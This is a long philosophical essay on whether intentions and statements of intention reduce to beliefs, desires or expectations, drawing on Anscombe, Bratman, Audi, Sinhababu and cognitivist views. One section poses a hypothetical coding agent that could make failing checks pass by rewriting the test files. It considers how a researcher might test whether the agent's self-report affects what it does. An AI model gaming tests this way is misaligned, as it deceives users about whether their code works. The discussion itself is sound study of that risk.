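# Whether statements of intention reduce to beliefs and expectations, and what that means for trusting AI self-reports

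## What a statement of intention is, and what reducing it would mean

A statement of intention is an utterance such as "I will do it" or "I intend to do it" from someone who has decided to act. People arrange meals, meetings and business deals around such statements, but philosophers disagree about what they involve. On one view, they provide only information about the future, in that the speaker believes she will act and the hearer comes to expect it. Opponents think they also involve either a state that steers the speaker's later choices or an obligation to another person. The dispute now has practical importance because AI systems produce fluent first-person sentences about what they are going to do, and users have to decide how far to rely on those sentences.

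### One sentence, three uses

Nadia and Tom share a flat and have run out of eggs. Nadia has a free day and says, "I will go to the shop today." In this setting, she is telling Tom what she has decided. The example is slightly altered from Lennertz (2023), *Uncertainty and Intention*.

Lennertz then puts the same sentence in different settings. Suppose Nadia always sleepwalks to the shop when she naps in the afternoon. She is about to lie down, and Tom asks where she will wander this time. If she answers "I will go to the shop today", she is predicting what she will do and hasn't decided to do it. Or suppose Tom is ill, has guests coming, and asks Nadia whether he can leave the eggs to her. If she gives the same answer, she has promised to get them, even though neither of them used the word "promise".

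The same sentence can be a prediction on one occasion and an expression of intention on another, as *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out, so grammar doesn't distinguish the two. One difference is in the grounds the speaker gives. If Nadia expects to sleepwalk to the shop and Tom asks why she will go, she cites the fact that she has gone there every time. If she has decided to go, she explains the purpose of the trip, which is that they need eggs. Marušić and Schwenkler rely heavily on this difference in *Intending is Believing*. They add that the same fact can serve as either kind of ground. The difficulty of an exam may lead a student to estimate that she will fail it, or to decide to fail it to prove a point.

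Intentions and predictions also differ in what the speaker can sensibly do next. If Nadia has decided to go, can only get there by car, and then lends the car to a neighbour for the whole day, she has made a planning mistake, and Lennertz imagines the flatmate protesting. If she had only predicted that she would go by car, lending it out would just give her a reason to revise the prediction.

The uses also differ in what has gone wrong if evening arrives and Nadia has not been to the shop. If she was making a forecast, she was mistaken about the world. If she was stating a decision, she has changed her mind or failed to do what she meant to do. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) treats such a failure as a mistake in performance, not in judgement. If she gave her word, Tom has a complaint against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes this kind of obligation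 as one that people take on voluntarily and owe only to those they have promised. Tom could also have released her from the promise. Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, illustrates this with the example of an eavesdropper. A neighbour who overhears the promise and knows how reliable Nadia is may expect the trip as firmly as Tom does, but cannot release her from it.

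### The terms

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. This definition leaves open whether that state is a kind of belief, which is disputed. An expectation is a belief, held with more or less confidence, that something will happen. Tom can have expectations about Nadia, the weather and himself. A prediction, like the sleepwalker's, is a statement about what will happen that is based on evidence.

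A commitment, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is a state that guides later choices and resists reconsideration without new reasons. On Lennertz's account, if Nadia is committed to going and does not change her mind, she will tend to go when the time comes, and she should. Until then, she will tend not to reconsider whether to go, and she should not. In everyday English a commitment is often a promise, but Nadia can commit herself in Bratman's sense without telling anyone, and can drop the plan for a good reason without wronging anyone. Marušić and Schwenkler use the word differently, for a commitment to the truth of "I will go", a kind of commitment they think every belief involves.

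To promise is to give one's word to another person, which most people think creates an obligation to that person. The act is distinct from the speaker's state of mind. On the usual view, someone who promises to go to the shop while planning to stay at home has still promised and is still bound.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

To reduce one thing to others is to hold that it consists of nothing more than those others. A pair of gloves, for example, is just a left glove and a right glove that match. Reduction is a stronger claim than saying that two things always go together. Someone might think that Nadia cannot intend to go without believing that she will, and still deny that her intention consists in that belief.

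Discussions of statements of intention contain three reductions of this sort, each with its own subject.

The reductive claim about the state of intending is that intending to go to the shop, for example, consists of other states of mind, typically a desire to go and a belief that one will. A theory of this form is called a conjunction analysis. The simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) is Robert Audi's, on which a person intends an action if she believes that she will perform it and has a suitable desire guiding her towards it. Marušić and Schwenkler propose reducing intention to belief alone. On their view, an intention is a belief about what one will do, held because of one's practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do rather than about what is likely to happen.

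The claim about the utterance is that a speaker who says "I will go to the shop today" expresses a belief and nothing else. Lennertz gives the best reasons for taking this seriously. Nadia can say that she will go to the shop today and then add that a friend will drag her there, as always, however hard she tries to get out of it. The addition removes any suggestion that she has decided to go, but her original sentence stands. She cannot add that she does not believe she will go without in effect taking the sentence back. Lennertz concludes that she directly expresses the belief. Her listener, Tom, has to infer the decision. He reasons that they need eggs and going is up to her, so she is probably not just predicting.

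On this account, the claim that "I will" only expresses a belief is roughly right about what the words mean but wrong about what Nadia communicates by saying them. She does express an intention, but indirectly, by relying on Tom to infer it. Whether the claim is right therefore depends largely on whether the philosopher making it is talking about the sentence or about the act of saying it to someone.

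One claim about promises is that they do no more than raise an expectation in the person who receives them. Most philosophers who give expectations the central place think that promissory obligation is real and that the expectation explains it, though a sceptic could use the same claim to mean that the obligation is an illusion. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes the idea as the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, replies that a promise gives assurance about the normative situation (who owes what to whom), not about what will happen.

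### Accepting one claim and rejecting another

One claim is about a state of a person's mind, another is about the use of some words, and the third is about a relation between two people. They seem to be true or false together because a single sentence can express a decision, convey a belief and make a promise. Nadia can decide to go to the shop and tell nobody, so that she has an intention but has made no statement or promise. She can also promise Tom that she will go while planning to spend the day in bed. Tom then expects her to go, although she has no intention of going. A complete theory of intending would not explain why Tom is entitled to complain in the second case, because Nadia lacks the intention that the theory describes.

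Donald Davidson distinguished an intention from the statement of it. He granted that someone who sincerely says "I will do it" must, under certain conditions, believe that he will, but held that "it may be the saying, not the intention, that implies belief" (quoted in Marušić and Schwenkler). A philosopher can therefore accept that the statement expresses a belief and still deny that intending is, or even involves, believing. Marušić and Schwenkler object that this makes intentions oddly hard to express, because whatever a person says to express one, she ends up expressing a related belief. Lennertz's account suggests an answer, because speakers communicate much that their words do not directly mean, and this could include a decision.

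Whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs is also a separate question from whether promises reduce to expectations. Someone can consistently hold that Nadia's intending to go is just her wanting to go and expecting that she will, and that her promise nonetheless gives Tom a right to insist on the trip or to waive it, which no expectation of his could give him. Someone else can consistently hold that intending is a commitment that no mixture of desire and belief can replicate, but that promises bind only because of the expectations they create.

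The claims are still relevant to one another. Roth argues that accepting a promise partly consists in intending that the other person do what she has promised. He adds that intending an action entails believing that it will happen. If both are right, then in accepting the promise Tom also expects it to be kept, and Roth uses this to defend Scanlon's view of promising against its critics. A thesis about a state of mind can thus support a conclusion about obligation, although it does not settle the matter alone. A reader who doubts the premise about belief can reject Roth's defence and still find other grounds for Scanlon's view.

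### A coding agent that says what it will not do

The same questions arise for software. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and change the files of a software project and run commands on them. Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a function that misreads dates. The project contains test files, small programs that check whether the function gives the right answers, and several of these checks fail. The agent could make them pass honestly, by repairing the function, or dishonestly, by rewriting the checks. The user mentions the worry that it will rewrite them, and the agent replies, "I will not edit the test files."

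The model produces that reply one token at a time. It takes in a text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the reply is complete. When the agent produced its sentence about the test files, the input contained the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the files the agent had opened, and everything the model had written so far. Many models also write out their working before they answer, by the same procedure. The model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities, come from earlier training and ordinarily do not change during the conversation.

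A session is one conversation with a language model, and the model can read the earlier text of that conversation when it produces its next reply. Half an hour into the repair, when the agent is choosing which file to change, its sentence about the test files is still part of the input and can influence the choice. In a very long session, the text may exceed what the model can take in at once. The software then cuts or summarises the older parts, so the sentence may disappear. If the user opens a new session the next morning, the model has the same parameters and will tend to act similarly in similar circumstances, but the sentence is no longer in its input. It returns only if a person or a piece of software has stored it, for example in a notes file or through a product's memory feature, and supplies it again. Nadia, who decides on Saturday evening to buy eggs on Sunday, normally remembers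 her decision the next morning without being reminded.

"I will not edit the test files" can be read in the same three ways as the sentence about the shop. As a forecast, it is correct if the agent leaves the files alone for any reason, including a setting that blocks all changes to the test folder. As a decision, it requires something in the system that steers later edits away from the tests and keeps doing so when the repair turns out to be hard. The sentence itself might play part of that role if the model tends to act in line with what it has already written. As a promise, it requires someone who owes the user something, and it is far from obvious whether that could be the agent, the company that runs it, or nobody.

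The break between sessions matters differently depending on whether "I will not" is read as a forecast, a decision or a promise. Suppose the agent rewrites a test on the second morning, in a fresh session. If "I will not" covered the whole repair job, the forecast was false. It is less clear that the agent has gone back on a decision, because the second session may contain nothing from the first that could count as the decision. And if there was a promise, the user may reasonably feel that its absence from the second session's text is no excuse.

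### Which evidence bears on which claim

Philosophers test the claim about the state mainly with cases. They describe someone who wants to do something and expects to do it, ask whether that amounts to intending to do it, and treat a clear "no" as a counterexample. Counting how often people do what they say cannot replace this work, because a researcher needs some idea of what an intention is before she can count the intentions people carry out. The evidence on the claim about the utterance is linguistic, and Lennertz's test of what Nadia can add without taking her sentence back is a typical example.

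The claim about the promise is partly moral and partly factual. Whether Nadia owes Tom a trip to the shop is a moral question, but experimenters can investigate whether people keep their word because they feel bound by it or because they dislike letting down someone who is counting on them. To do so, they have to vary what the hearer expects while holding the promise fixed, or vary the promise while holding the expectation fixed.

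A self-report is what a person or an AI system says about its own states, tendencies or future behaviour. A self-prediction is a self-report that someone scores against what the speaker then does. For the coding agent, the link between statement and act is the easiest thing to study. A researcher could run the date repair a thousand times and count how often the agent says that it will leave the tests alone and then does so. A high count would make the statement a good forecast, but it would not show that the statement had any effect. To test for an effect, the researcher could delete the statement before the editing begins, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent changes the tests more often.

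Even a large effect would not establish that the agent intended anything, because that depends on what intending requires. If it requires a desire and a belief, the researcher has to find states in the system that count as each. If it requires a commitment in Bratman's sense, she can run a more practical experiment in which she makes the honest repair steadily harder, gives the agent no new reason to edit the tests, and records the point at which it starts to edit them.

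## Whether wanting and expecting to act add up to intending

On one view, intending to act is just wanting to act and expecting to, so anyone who finds both states in a person has found an intention. Philosophers have defended increasingly elaborate versions of this view since the 1970s. They added much of the detail to handle cases in which someone wants and expects to act but has not decided on anything.

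### The analysis and its attractions

In its plainest form, the conjunction analysis sets two conditions. A person S intends to do an action A if and only if

1. S wants to do A, and
2. S believes that S will do A.

"Want" has a broad sense here. In *Intentions in tension*, Tolvanen (2019) gives the example of cleaning the toilet, which people can want to do in this sense without craving it. The philosopher Myles Brand objected that people who act out of duty often intend things they do not desire. Tolvanen replies that they can want the act as a means to doing their duty.

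Monroe Beardsley came closest to holding the plain version. According to Roughley's *Intention, Belief and the Irreducibility Thesis*, he described an intention as "a co-referring want-belief pair", meaning a want and a belief about the same action. Robert Audi's 1973 version sets more conditions. The agent must believe that she will, or probably will, do A. She must want to do A and not have temporarily forgotten that she wants to. She must also have no incompatible want that is equally strong or stronger, unless she is unaware of that want or of the conflict. If Nadia wants to go to the shop and wants just as much to spend all day in bed, then on Audi's account she intends neither, as long as she is aware of both wants and the conflict between them.

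Wayne Davis (1984) added a causal link. On his account, a person intends something if she believes it will happen, and believes this because she desires it and thinks the desire will move her to bring it about. Roughley points out that this is no longer strictly a conjunction, since Davis identifies the intention with an expectation that has a particular cause.

This view is appealing partly because it explains intention using beliefs and desires, which any account of human action needs anyway. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that people's reasons for acting consist of a favourable attitude and a belief, which together cause the action, so it was natural to hope that intentions for the future consisted of the same things. Davidson later gave up that hope because he came to think that someone can intend to do something, such as write a book review, before taking any step towards it. His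 early account relied on there being an action, and in such cases there is none.

The belief condition also separates intending from hoping. On Audi's view, as the website Hist-Analytic summarises it, a person intends a result if she thinks her action will probably bring it about, and only hopes for it if she thinks the chances are poor. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, mentions another advantage. On Audi's account, a person who forms an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than she wants to do anything else. If what people most want bears on what it is rational for them to do, that would explain how an intention can make an action rational.

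### Anscombe on grounds and mistakes

Anscombe wrote *Intention* before any of these analyses appeared, but her contrast between intention and prediction is a good test of them. She uses "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention, and calls a forecast based on evidence an estimate of the future. She starts from the difference in the speaker's grounds rather than from the feeling that everyone can just tell an estimate from an expression of intention. The grounds for an estimate are evidence, while the grounds for an intention are reasons for acting, if there are any.

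*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* reads the early sections as implying that the contrast between reasons for action and justifications for belief cannot by itself explain how intending to act differs from expecting to. Someone who does not yet know what an intention is may not know what a reason for acting is either. Anscombe then defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question still applies if the person answers "for no particular reason", but not if she did not know she was doing the thing. Near the end of the book, Anscombe extends the test to predictions, which express an intention when the same question applies to them.

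Nadia can therefore pass the test without having a purpose. If she has decided to go to the shop and Tom asks why, she can say that she just feels like it. But if she expects to sleepwalk there and gives the same answer, she has misunderstood his question.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man walks round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the shopping list reads "eggs, butter, rice". The man picks up margarine by mistake, and the detective, who cannot see the label, also writes "eggs, butter, rice". The two lists are now identical, and both differ from the basket in the same way. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he has to put the margarine back and fetch the butter. Changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not correct it. The detective's mistake is in his record, so he has to change what he wrote, not what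 is in the basket.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) notes that philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Anscombe allows for exceptions. If the shop has run out of butter, the shopper may have made no mistake in what he did and been wrong only about what he could buy. Her claim that "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance" applies only to failures that do not come from a false belief about means or possibilities.

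The shopping list example is good evidence that an intention is not just an estimate of what one will do. It is weaker evidence against the conjunction analysis, because wants have the same direction of fit as the list. As Tolvanen explains, the list can stand for the content of a desire as well as an intention. A defender of the analysis can therefore compare the want to the list and the belief to the detective's record.

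But a want can go unsatisfied and a belief can prove false without anyone having made a mistake in performance. A farmer may want rain tomorrow and confidently expect it, but if the day stays dry, he has not done anything badly. A defender could say that the analysis applies only to what a person does, which excludes rain but not Nadia's sleepwalking. She may want to walk to the shop in her sleep, because Tom finds it funny, and expect that she will. If she lies still all afternoon, she has not made a mistake in carrying anything out.

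### Wanting and expecting without having decided

The sleepwalker who looks forward to her walk meets both conditions of the plain analysis, but she has not decided to walk. In Davis's own example, which Tolvanen quotes, someone pushes John out of a helicopter above a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he hits the water, and he wants to scare them because his arch-enemy is fishing there. Davis thinks John obviously does not intend to scare the fish.

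Audi was willing to accept a result of this kind. In his example, a man wants to insult someone and believes that his involuntary grimace will do it. If he has no competing wants, Audi's conditions imply that he intends the insult, and Tolvanen reports that Audi seems to have counted this in favour of the account. But it is a serious problem for the account, because the man can't help grimacing. If he intends the insult, "intend" no longer distinguishes what people set out to do from what they are glad to have happen to them.

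Davis's causal link between wanting and expecting rules out the cases of John and Nadia, the sleepwalker. John expects to scare the fish because he is falling towards them, not because he wants to scare them. Nadia expects to sleepwalk because she has always done so. A different objection to Davis's account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the belief plays no part in producing the action. The desire moves the person to act, and the belief is only a prediction that it will.

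The causal link does not exclude another kind of case. Nadia is weighing up whether to go to a party tonight or stay at home and revise for an exam. She knows from experience that her liking for company is usually the stronger motive, so she expects that she will go. Her expectation is based on her desire, and she believes that the desire will lead her to go. She therefore meets all of Davis's conditions. Yet she is still comparing the options, and if Tom asks whether she is going, she can truthfully say, "I haven't decided, but I expect so."

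Davis could reply that she has decided and won't admit it. That may be true of some people, but it is hard to defend if she is still looking for reasons to stay in and would act on a good one. He could also say that she does not fully believe she will go as long as she is weighing the options. But people can be very confident about what they will decide, and Audi requires only the belief that one probably will act. So it seems someone can have the desire, the belief and the link between them while still undecided about what to do.

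Foreseen side effects also test the conjunction analysis. In a case that goes back to Anscombe, a man earns his wages by pumping water into a house's cistern, learns that the water is poisoned, and carries on pumping. He expects to poison the people inside but does not want to, so the analysis implies, plausibly, that he does not intend to. Whether he poisons them intentionally is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the poisoning as intentional, but on Anscombe's definition it is not if he can truthfully say that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job.

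The plain analysis has more trouble if the man would welcome the deaths, perhaps because he stands to inherit the house. He is still pumping only for his wages and would pump the same way if the water were clean. But he now wants to poison the inhabitants and believes that he will, so he meets both conditions. If somebody purified the water, he would be disappointed and keep pumping, whereas a man who intended to poison the household would look for more poison. Davis's version again gives a better answer, because this man's expectation is based on the state of the water and not on his hopes. However, the natural way to explain why that answer is better was to mention what a person with an intention would do next.

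### Bratman's argument from what intentions do

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Michael Bratman argues that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do, and that their intentions are typically parts of larger plans. Such plans let them coordinate their own actions over time and coordinate with each other. In his view, ordinary desires and beliefs do not do this.

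Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) develops the point with the example of a trip to a library called Tanner. Bratman might want to go to Tanner at noon more than anything else and still seriously consider skipping work to go to a concert. Once he intends to go to Tanner, he tends to stop considering the concert unless something new comes up. He also has to work out how to get there, so he looks at the bus timetable and forms a further intention to take a particular bus. And he does not make plans that would have him somewhere else at noon. Someone whose strongest desire is to go, but who has not formed the intention, need not do any of this.

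Bratman develops the ban on incompatible plans most precisely. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one plan that contains no contradiction. They are strongly consistent if that plan could also be carried out while everything she believes is true. He thinks a rational person's intentions must be strongly consistent, other things being equal, because an inconsistent plan is no use for coordination. Her desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Bratman can want to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational, but he would be open to criticism if he intended to do both.

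Choices between equally good options are a problem for Audi in particular. Bratman observes that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that they find equally attractive. If two shops are equally near and equally cheap, Nadia wants to go to each as much as to the other, so on Audi's account she can intend to go to neither. Yet she can just pick one. Audi could say that when she picks a shop, she comes to want to go there more. But nothing about the shops has changed, so her want would have to be stronger because she picked, and Audi's analysis was supposed to explain what picking consists in.

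Bratman argues that people do better in the long run if they treat their plans as fairly fixed, look for means to carry them out and keep them consistent. On this theory, an intention is not an additional reason for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his worry that if it were, someone who decided on a bad plan would gain a reason for it just by deciding, and that reason might tip the balance.

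This leaves a problem with individual cases. If the long-run benefits of the habit give someone a reason to follow it on a particular occasion, her decision has given her an extra reason after all. If they do not, the way of thinking she was advised to adopt is sometimes irrational. Bratman has since argued that the rules apply to combinations of attitudes. It is irrational to intend an end, believe that some means is necessary and not intend the means, but a person can resolve the conflict by giving up the end. Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think there are no such special requirements and only the reasons for the actions themselves matter. If they are right, Bratman has described how people plan but has not found a standard that applies to intentions and not to desires.

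### Whether beliefs and desires could play the same parts

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, replies that suitably arranged desires and beliefs can do what Bratman describes. On his account, Nadia intends that there be eggs in the flat if three conditions hold. She desires that there be eggs there. She believes that a certain situation will arise, such as the shop being open this afternoon, and that going to the shop then would make it more likely that the flat has eggs. And if she came to believe that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would lead her to go without any further reasoning about what to do.

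This theory differs from the conjunction analysis because it no longer requires her to believe that she will succeed. Sinhababu's example is a basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out. He knows that the ball will probably miss, but his teammates would be upset to hear that he hadn't intended it to go in. There is a large, separate dispute about whether intending requires a belief about what one will do.

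Sinhababu uses this account to explain each of Bratman's points. Intentions control conduct because desires, combined with beliefs about means, move people to act. People with intentions think about means because a desire draws attention to whatever would help satisfy it. A person who wants to get to Tanner, for example, notices the bus timetable.

Sinhababu says resistance to reconsideration needs little explanation, because people don't usually reconsider their beliefs without new evidence either. Michael Ridge, another reductionist, had added to the analysis a desire not to deliberate further unless new information turns up. Sinhababu rejects this addition because desires direct attention. People who wanted not to deliberate would keep watching their thoughts for signs of deliberation, and most people who have made up their minds don't do this.

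Sinhababu also thinks Bratman overstates how stable intentions are. A hungry man enters a pie-eating contest intending to eat three pies, but loses interest as the first one fills him up. Susie intends to leave her boyfriend tonight and knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu thinks that seeing and hearing him strengthens her desire to stay. This explains well why some intentions are firmer than others. It does not refute Bratman, who claimed only that people with intentions are disposed not to reconsider, and a disposition can fail under pressure. Bratman can also say that Susie has failed by her own standards, which is different from saying that her desires changed in strength.

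The reply about incompatible plans is more ingenious. At eight in the morning, Mike has no wish to go to Tanner, but he believes that by noon he will intend to go and will go. That belief is enough to stop him from making other plans for noon, just as believing he won't be Pope at noon stops him from planning to issue a papal bull then. Sinhababu therefore argues that beliefs about our future actions can prevent us from making incompatible plans, and that intentions normally come with such beliefs.

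When Nadia lends her car to a neighbour, she makes a planning mistake only if she intends to drive to the shop, not if she merely predicts that she will. A belief about the trip explains why she makes no other plans for the afternoon, but not why she should keep the car available. Sinhababu could answer that her desire for eggs explains why she would do so. But he says he is not giving an account of what makes action rational, so he leaves open why lending the car is a mistake.

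A case from Bratman shows the same disagreement. A man plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both, but it is sensible for him to try for each. On Sinhababu's account he appears to intend to hit each target, since he wants to and believes that his shots make it more likely. Bratman says that the man cannot rationally intend both, and concludes that he is trying to hit each target without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option, on which he intends both and other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency.

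The reductionist reply is fairly successful as a description of human psychology, but much of its success comes from the requirement that the desire and belief would produce action "without further practical reasoning". That requirement excludes Nadia while she is still weighing up the party. It is also close to requiring that the matter be settled for her. A reductionist can reasonably answer that being settled just is this arrangement of desire and belief. Tolvanen, who defends Sinhababu against several older objections, still criticises his use of a condition about what would happen, and King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks for a clearer account of how intention differs from practical reasoning.

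Sinhababu limits his claim to humans. He grants that people could build AIs on Bratman's model, with intentions that do not consist of beliefs and desires. So even if Nadia's intentions consist entirely of beliefs and desires, a coding agent's intentions might not.

### Avowals as knowledge of what one will do

Reductionists and Bratman agree that an intention is a state of mind, which suggests that someone who says "I intend to go to the shop" is reporting that state. Hamilton (2008) rejects this suggestion in *Intention and the Authority of Avowals*. An avowal of intention is a first-person, present-tense statement of what one intends. Hamilton argues that it expresses direct knowledge of a future action, which the speaker does not gain by examining her present states or dispositions.

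Hamilton compares avowals of intention to avowals of belief. If Tom asks Nadia whether she believes that the shop is open, she thinks about the shop and its opening hours, and doesn't need to inspect her mind. If he asks whether she intends to go, she likewise thinks about the trip and whether to make it. Hamilton concludes that avowals of intention are about the future action, and are a kind of prediction that does not rest on evidence. He thinks that treating them as reports of a motivational state leaves unexplained why intentions are directed at the future and why speakers have a special authority about them. He also defends his view against the objection that belief and intention have different directions of fit.

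A more serious difficulty is that people can know only what is true. Suppose Nadia says she intends to go to the shop, then breaks her ankle on the stairs and never goes. She did not know that she would go, but she was not wrong about what she intended. As Bratman remarks of starting his car, a person can intend to do something whether or not he does it. Hamilton might reply that Nadia's statement expresses knowledge only when all goes well. But something was still true of her when she spoke, and it is easy to say what it was if she was reporting a state of mind.

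Paul Grice raised a related worry about the source of this knowledge. If deciding to do something entitled people to believe they would do it, without enough evidence beforehand, then decision would be what he called "licensed wishful thinking". He proposed that people infer what they will do from what they have decided and what they know of their own abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that not all knowledge can need such prior evidence, since people often know what they believe without observation or inference. That makes Hamilton's view possible, but a trip to the shop, unlike a belief, depends on things like being able to walk there and the shop being open.

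Tom's reaction to Nadia's avowal also counts against Hamilton. He may accept that she intends to go and still doubt that she will, because she often falls asleep in the afternoon. If her avowal expressed knowledge of the trip itself, then in doubting that she will go, Tom would also be doubting what she avowed, but hearers do not normally treat such doubt that way.

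## Whether an intention is a special kind of belief

If Nadia breaks her ankle on the stairs, she cannot have known that she would go to the shop, but she may well have believed it. Her fall is therefore not a counterexample to cognitivism about intention, which ties intending to belief rather than knowledge. According to weak cognitivism, anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. According to strong cognitivism, her intention is itself such a belief. The strong version is a more radical reduction than the conjunction analysis because it does not add a separate desire to the belief. Someone who intended to act without believing that she would act would be a counterexample to both versions, while someone who had the right sort of belief but no intention would be a counterexample only to the strong one.

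Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, describes what philosophers hope to gain by linking intention to belief. Suppose Nadia intends to bake a cake and believes that she won't manage it unless she buys eggs. If she keeps the plan but doesn't intend to buy eggs, she is irrational. Kieran Setiya explains this as a fault in her beliefs. If intending involves believing, she believes that she will bake the cake. Her beliefs then imply that she will buy eggs, and she has failed to draw that obvious conclusion. A rule about planning would then be a rule about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a gap that Bratman found in such explanations. Nadia could fix the fault in her beliefs just by coming to believe that she will buy eggs, and it is unclear why she must also intend to.

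### What has to be added to the belief

The sleepwalker believes she will go to the shop but does not intend to, so a cognitivist has to say what an intention requires besides this belief.

Paul Grice's 1971 account reduces intention to belief the least, because it includes a state he calls willing, which is not a belief and which he does not try to reduce to one. On this account, a person who intends an action wills it and infers from her willing that she will do it. Clark (2020), in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, shows why the inference matters with the example of someone who wills to get sick because she doesn't want to go to school. She also believes that she will get sick, but only because her throat is scratchy and her muscles ache. She doesn't intend to get sick, since her belief rests on her symptoms rather than on her willing.

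Clark thinks Grice's conditions are still too weak. In his example, an employee longs to scold his boss, knows that his self-control will fail sooner or later, and infers from his longing that he will do it. He expects to scold his boss but doesn't intend to, much as Nadia could expect to go to the party while she was still deciding whether to go.

Gilbert Harman proposed in 1976 that an intention is a conclusion of practical reasoning. This seems to leave out intentions that people form on the spur of the moment, for no particular reason. Harman later defined an intention by its effects, as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can guide and motivate action through practical thought. Setiya gives a similar account, but adds that the belief is also about the person's reason for acting. Both accounts do without a separate desire, but require the belief to have a power to motivate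 action that most beliefs lack.

David Velleman tried to explain how an expectation could move someone to act. In his early work, he held that an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true. On this view, people have a general desire to know what they are doing. If Nadia expects to go to the shop, this desire gives her a motive to go, because going will confirm her expectation. She also wants this particular expectation to come true, and she sees it as one that will make itself true. Velleman later replaced the general desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own wants. Bratman objects that this explanation applies too widely. If people are generally motivated to do what they expect to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step should have some motivation to trip.

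Marušić and Schwenkler think an intention differs from other beliefs in being based on practical reasoning, rather than in involving a special desire or power. They borrow Velleman's distinction between accepting something to reflect the truth and accepting it to create the truth. The sleepwalker aims to reflect the truth when she concludes that she will end up at the shop, while Nadia aims to create it when she decides to go. Nadia's reasons have to show that the trip is worth making, not that it would be good to believe she will make it. Being paid to believe that she would go would therefore not give her the right kind of reason.

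They use Anscombe's question "Why?" to deal with intentions that people form for no reason. They say a belief can be a practical conclusion without any conscious deliberation, as long as that question applies to it.

An intention must also differ from a belief about side effects. In Marušić and Schwenkler's example, Petra decides to fly to Paris and expects the flight to contribute to global warming. She may weigh both facts before deciding. But only her belief that she will fly is an intention, because flying is her means of getting to Paris and the pollution is not a means to anything she wants. Marušić and Schwenkler thus reduce the state of intending to belief, but they don't reduce practical reasoning to theoretical reasoning, which is reasoning about what is true. Velleman goes further and treats practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning.

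### The arguments for cognitivism

The most popular argument starts from how people speak. People normally express a belief by asserting something, and an intention by asserting that they will act. Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that the two states are probably the same. In their view, "I intend to go" is like "I believe it's raining", which people tend to say when they are not quite sure. Grice had imagined a supporting conversation in which a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there because the police are going to question him and he could be in prison. His baffled listener tells him he should have said he would go if he could.

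Levy doubts that the way we state intentions shows that intending involves believing. A five-year-old who announces "I am going to be prime minister" is expressing a wish, and nobody concludes from this that wishing involves believing. Perhaps "I will go" expresses an intention as a groan expresses pain, without asserting anything. Levy does not develop this idea, and claims only that cognitivists need to rule it out.

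Levy's other reply grants that "I will go" is an assertion. It is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", and just as absurd to think it. If intending entailed believing, it should be equally absurd to decide to do something without believing that one will do it. Levy thinks it far from clear that this is absurd. Anscombe describes a man who is determined not to break down under torture and is as certain as he can be that he will break down. Levy suggests that because the speaker has asserted "I will go", hearers assume he believes it, and that this assumption can be false.

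If so, a speaker should be able to cancel the assumption. Levy tries "I am going to scale this mountain but I don't believe I'll make it", concedes that it may sound wrong, and then tries "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it". The second sentence sounds fine, but it is a poor test because cognitivists already hold that people say "I intend" when they are unsure. His conclusion could still hold without this test. If Lennertz is right that "I will go" directly expresses the belief and only indirectly the decision, then the speaker's choice of words conveys the belief, and the sentence gives no reason to think that Nadia has the belief when she decides to go and tells nobody.

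A separate argument for a link between intention and belief is that people plan around what they intend. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she arranges to meet friends there and not in New York, which would be puzzling if she had no view about where she would be. Velleman asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he is agnostic about it. Levy answers that other people can plan on it because Velleman has told them he will be there. To make his own tentative plans, Velleman need only believe that he has a reasonable chance of being there.

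Marušić and Schwenkler argue for their own view from Bratman's demand that intentions be consistent with beliefs. Imagination doesn't face this demand, since someone can imagine rain while believing that it is sunny. They explain the difference by claiming that beliefs are supposed to be true and acts of imagination are not, and they infer that intentions are supposed to be true as well. The inference is not compelling, because Bratman already explains the demand by the needs of coordination, and a plan can be useless for coordination without being false.

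Cognitivists also appeal to the way people know what they are doing. If Nadia is opening a window and Tom asks what the noise is, she can tell him without watching her hands. Velleman and Setiya explain this knowledge by saying that her intention already contains a belief about what she is doing, which amounts to knowledge when things go well. Levy objects that the same explanation would give people knowledge of what they are going to do, which is much harder to accept.

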